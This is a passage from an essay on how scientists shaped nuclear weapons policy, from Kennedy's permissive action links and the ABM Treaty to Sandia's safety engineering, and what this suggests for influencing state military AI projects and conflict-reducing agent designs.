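President Kennedy therefore had his own reason to want the locks. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, reviewed the available equipment in May 1962 and judged that it would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from firing without permission in a crisis. The equipment could not guarantee that a weapon would stay unusable if a foreign power seized it. Wiesner estimated the costs of five programmes, and in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy chose the broadest, which covered American as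 well as allied forces under NATO commands and cost about $23 million.

Wiesner's memo also described an arrangement that the armed forces could accept. Any level of command could hold the code, and if circumstances demanded it, the American officer guarding a weapon could have it too, which would leave the unit as ready to fire as before. Kennedy could therefore decide on the hardware before deciding who would hold the codes.

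General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the joint committee that locks were useful in certain places, but he feared that a nuclear strike might destroy a headquarters and leave American troops with weapons they couldn't fire. Holifield partly agreed. His committee had wanted locks where foreign forces might get hold of a weapon, and thought Kennedy had gone too far by including American ships. Even so, the project had the highest national priority by March 1963, according to a list in President and the Bomb's *Document Library*.

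The locks spread more slowly to the long-range missiles based in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for those missiles until officials had considered a feasibility report. Robert McNamara, defence secretary at the time, later insisted that he had made sure the locks were installed. A former launch officer has claimed that the Air Force then kept the codes set to zeros for years, which the Air Force denies. If the claim is true, the scientists' success in getting locks installed did not change who could fire the missiles during those years.

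The declassified papers show fairly clearly how the proposal for the locks moved from the laboratory to Congress to the president, but not how much credit each deserves. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) identifies control over allies as the original reason for the locks. Agnew was offering political leaders firmer command of weapons they already intended to keep, so he did not have to convince anyone that nuclear threats were wrong.

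The closest equivalent in the strait example is a safeguard that blocks an ultimatum until an authorized official confirms it. A president or prime minister might want this safeguard even if the admirals disliked the delay, but it would not restrain a leader who wanted to send an ultimatum.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a harder test of scientists' influence because it required two rival governments to give up something that sounded purely defensive. American arms-control experts argued that missile defences were dangerous. If one side could strike first and then shoot down most of the missiles the other had left, the other would build more missiles to get through, and in a crisis each might fear that the other was about to attack. When Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967,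 Kosygin answered that defence was moral. Five years later, the treaty limited each country to two defended sites.

The political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an "epistemic community" with developing the theory of nuclear arms control. He uses the term for a network of experts with recognized knowledge, common values and a shared policy aim. Some members blamed tension between states on clashing interests and others blamed the weapons themselves, but both groups supported the same immediate steps. In Adler's account, the US government adopted their theory as a basis for negotiation, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. Leaders depended unusually heavily on experts' models of nuclear war because they had never experienced one.

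Adler describes how these experts, besides publishing, worked out verification methods, helped to win over Congress and prepared bargaining positions for the talks. Many had earned their access through weapons work. Wiesner, for instance, had been staff director of a government study of nuclear defence in the 1950s, and its findings convinced him that no programme could really protect the population. Many senior officers nevertheless found the experts' theories "odd".

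Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is the main account of the Soviet side. It covers groups such as Pugwash, a series of conferences where scientists from both blocs had met since 1957. According to a review of the book in *Physics Today*, American and Soviet officials tended to dismiss the scientists as "amateurs". Evangelista argues that the scientists still influenced Soviet policy, partly because some Soviet participants could reach the leadership.

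Evangelista describes "the paradox of state strength" in one of the closing chapters. Outsiders have few ways to influence a highly centralized state, but once its leader accepts an idea, the state can act on it quickly. A merged national AI laboratory would probably work the same way, since persuading one person in the right position could change every agent it produced.

Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and interest, can account for the treaty without the scientists. Missile defences were very expensive and did not work well. Moscow had reason to fear American technology, and in 1969 the American programme survived in the Senate by a single vote. Both governments could see reasons to stop. Adler replies that people must understand an interest before they can act on it, and Kosygin's answer in 1967 suggests that this one was not obvious. But the material situation and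 the ideas changed in the same years, so their effects are difficult to separate.

*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* suggests that the unofficial talks, if they had any effect, made Soviet negotiators more willing to propose extensive limits, but that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty probably did not depend on them. The Soviet evidence is incomplete. Matthew Evangelista told an interviewer in 1994 that the archives held less than one might hope (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*). In a later review for ISSF, he credited newer research with a much richer account of the Soviet scientists than his own. It seems likely that scientists affected the treaty's timing and terms, but it is much less certain that there would have been no treaty without them. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

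### Military AI: declarations and rules

Few of the many government statements on military AI since 2012 are binding. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued that year and revised in 2023, is an exception because department officials must follow it. It requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before troops receive them. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, was working in the Pentagon when he led the group that drafted the original directive, so the persuasion came from within the department.

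The directive is not a ban, and the department can waive its reviews in an emergency or rewrite the whole policy. Outsiders cannot tell how many weapons the reviews have altered or stopped. The directive also covers only weapons, so an AI agent that only advises commanders in a crisis needs no review under it.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so the statement was a bigger step for China. Neither side agreed to inspections or announced any change to its forces. American and Chinese experts had discussed military AI in unofficial meetings since 2019. These meetings may have had a Pugwash-like influence on the statement, but the order of events is poor evidence that they did. The statement also allows a human to rely on an AI model's advice when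 making the decision.

The international summits on military AI have lost the support of the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. Both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the declaration in Seoul the next year, and neither country signed the one in Spain in February 2026. All three documents were voluntary.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have not produced the binding rules they aimed for. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed to start negotiating a rulebook. The talks work by consensus, so any of the 128 parties to the underlying convention can block a result. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United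 States asked for five years to discuss optional guidelines. On the last morning, delegates settled for two more years of talks on rules that may or may not be binding.

Campaigners told ABC News that most countries favoured work on a treaty. By that measure they have persuaded many governments, but mostly ones that do not lead in building the weapons. Someone trying to make military AI agents less prone to conflict could make the same mistake, collecting signatures from dozens of foreign ministries without reaching any defence ministry that will deploy the agents.

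### Which conditions hold for AI agents

The locks on nuclear weapons succeeded because presidents, legislators and most officers also wanted to prevent an unauthorized explosion. Some conflict-reducing AI designs have the same appeal. Developers could present training against spite as quality control. A surrogate goal would be harder to present that way, and a general reluctance to threaten looks more like the advice that Truman rejected.

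Some insiders have access today, such as the OpenAI engineers due to work inside combatant commands. Their position is less secure than that of Wiesner, who worked for the president, because a company employee who irritates a commander is easy to replace.

The counterpart abroad is the weakest of the three. Chinese and Western AI scientists do have a channel, having met regularly since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. But Pugwash had the advantage of a simple message about missile-defence sites, which could be counted by satellite. Satellite images cannot show how an agent responds to a threat, so a Chinese scientist who took home a proposal for matching agents would have to explain how Beijing could check the American one.

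A counterpart matters less for designs that a state can adopt alone, as Kennedy did with the locks. The return argument's third premise is therefore too broad. It fits requests to give up a weapon or a threat much better than requests to make an existing one easier to control.

### Ways to influence a state project

The most direct way to influence a project of the kind Aschenbrenner predicts would be through its staff. A history of weapon safety by an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designed the electrical parts of American bombs, gives an example of what staff can do (National Security Archive, 2022). In 1954, problems with a safety switch threatened to delay production. The vice president in charge of development told Del Olson, the Sandia engineer working on the switch, that a delay was unacceptable, even if avoiding one made the weapon less safe. Olson and his colleagues still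 fixed the switch in time.

Staff can only improve the parts they control. Around 1952, the military services and the Atomic Energy Commission argued over who should design which parts of a bomb. Sandia's president, Donald Quarles, kept the arming and fuzing systems for the laboratory when hardly anyone thought of them as a safety matter, and Sandia's engineers later put their safety switches in those systems. The equivalent for AI researchers might be to keep responsibility for training data, or for the software that passes an agent's messages to the outside world, before anyone decides that these are strategic.

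Technical standards are a less conspicuous way to influence security establishments. In 1952 Sandia set up a group to share designs and choose standard components, mainly to save time and effort. By 1955 the group's discussions had produced much of the laboratory's thinking on safety. A state AI project would also need common tests and components. If researchers wrote a test for spiteful bargaining into those standards, every team would have to run it, and they wouldn't need to debate nuclear strategy first.

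The Sandia group also shows why evaluators should be independent. Its members ran the weapon projects whose safety they discussed. When two of them, Don Cotter and Lee Hollingsworth, disagreed about whether a bomb needed one arming switch or two, nobody could settle the question, so both designs went into service. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of a type developed in Hollingsworth's project. A single low-voltage switch kept one from exploding. A body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could give an independent second opinion if the project gave the institute's testers clearance and let them report to someone outside the chain of command.

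Anyone can read a published method without a security clearance. The Chicago scientists could not publish their case in 1945, but the arms-control theorists of the 1960s wrote books and articles that officials in both the United States and the Soviet Union could read. A training method could spread in the same way, but researchers would have to publish it before the work becomes secret. They should include the tests showing that it does not weaken the agent, since a defence ministry will ask about that first.
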